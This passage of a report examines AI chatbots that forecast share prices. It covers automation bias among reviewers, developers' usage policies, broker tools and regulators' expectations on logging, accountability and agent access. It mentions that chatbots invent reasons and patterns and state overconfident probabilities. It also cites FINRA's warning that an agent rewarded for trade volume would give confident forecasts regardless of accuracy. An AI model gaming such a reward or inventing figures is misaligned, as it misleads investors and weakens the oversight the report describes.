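More time may not be enough, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

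Those radiologists could see the evidence in the scan. Someone reviewing a price forecast can check the quoted prices against the data and see whether the model has misread a Bollinger Band, but can't tell from the chart whether 75% should have been 51%. The CNMV researchers' experience is consistent with this, as correcting the chatbots' arithmetic and outdated figures did not raise the hit rate.

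Human review could even make matters worse if clients treat a professional's approval as evidence that the forecast is good.

### Developers' and brokers' own policies

Some AI developers restrict financial advice through their terms of use. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 treats investment advice as a high-risk use. A business that uses Claude to advise consumers must have a qualified professional review the content first, and must disclose its use of AI. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 forbid tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. In its terms, Google only tells users not to rely on its generative AI for financial advice.

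Anthropic's conditions resemble the SFC's rules for high-risk uses, but they are terms of a contract between two companies. Anthropic can cut off a business that breaks them, but an investor who loses money would usually have no claim under that contract. The conditions also don't help someone who uploads a chart to Claude directly, because that person isn't using another business's product.

Google's approach puts the responsibility on the user, which is a weak safeguard if the chatbot still answers with a target price and a confidence score. A developer could do more by having its chatbot decline to give a probability for short-term price moves, or default to 50% unless it has evidence for another number.

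Brokers can design a tool that leaves forecasting to the customer. Robinhood's Cortex, announced in 2025, explains why a share has moved. It was also meant to suggest options trades that fit the customer's own view of where the price is heading.

This avoids the worst of the overconfidence problem, but an explanation of yesterday's move can still contain an invented reason, and a customer may take it as a sign of where the price will go next. Turning a hunch into an options trade can also increase the risk, because a modest price move can wipe out an option's entire value.

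### Records and responsibility

ESMA expects firms to keep records of any complaints and of how they use AI, including data sources, algorithms, decision-making processes and later changes. FINRA suggests storing prompts and answers and noting which model version produced each answer. Logs matter more for language models than for ordinary software, because the same question can get a different answer the next day and a complaint may depend on the exact wording.

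American brokers must follow FINRA's rules on communications and record-keeping for what a chatbot tells customers, according to Covington's *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (2025). They generally have to keep business communications for at least three years. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes strong logging as an emerging "baseline" expectation for AI agents, although no formal rule has changed.

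Regulators agree that firms remain responsible when they use AI. ESMA's guidance holds a firm's management responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The SFC wants senior managers involved throughout a system's life and, according to Freshfields, these managers must put qualified people in charge of developing or buying the model. Li argues that a Chinese analyst who signs a report is responsible for all of it, including the parts AI wrote. After the Founder Securities case, Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, proposed that brokers record every AI edit and trace it to the employee who made it.

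Large parts of the UK financial industry already have to name the senior managers responsible for particular activities. In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good practice that encourage firms to assign responsibility for AI and to test its results across customer groups. The examples add no requirements, according to EconoTimes. The FCA also regards firms as responsible for AI services they buy from others, and wants reports of major incidents to include significant AI failures and near misses. That might cover a tool that gave thousands of customers an invented price, but probably not one whose forecasts were no better than chance, because there would be no visible failure to report.

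AI agents that can act on a forecast add to the risk. FINRA's report for 2027 advises brokers to give agents narrow access to their systems and not let them trade, make payments or alter accounts (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). It also suggests detailed logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. A broker that followed this advice could let an agent analyse a chart but not buy the share, so an invented pattern would not lead to a trade unless a person was involved. The advice is timely because a quarter of the firms FINRA oversees now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier.

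FINRA had warned the year before that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to act against investors' interests. For example, an agent rewarded for the number of trades its customers make would do well by giving confident forecasts, right or wrong. The SEC's withdrawn proposal addressed conflicts like this one.

The logs could also be used to run the missing test of skill. Suppose a broker's tool makes 1,000 one-day forecasts every trading day, and hits on the same day have a correlation of 0.05 (an assumed figure). Each day's forecasts then carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. If different days are independent, a year of 250 trading days provides the equivalent of about 4,900 independent forecasts, which gives the hit rate a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If the true hit rate were two percentage points above the no-skill baseline, the difference would be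 nearly three standard errors.

The broker would have recorded each forecast before the outcome, so the model couldn't have memorised the answer and the broker couldn't drop the failures unnoticed. To check how often the tool's 75% forecasts came true, the broker would only need to add the later prices, which are public, but neither ESMA nor FINRA asks it to.
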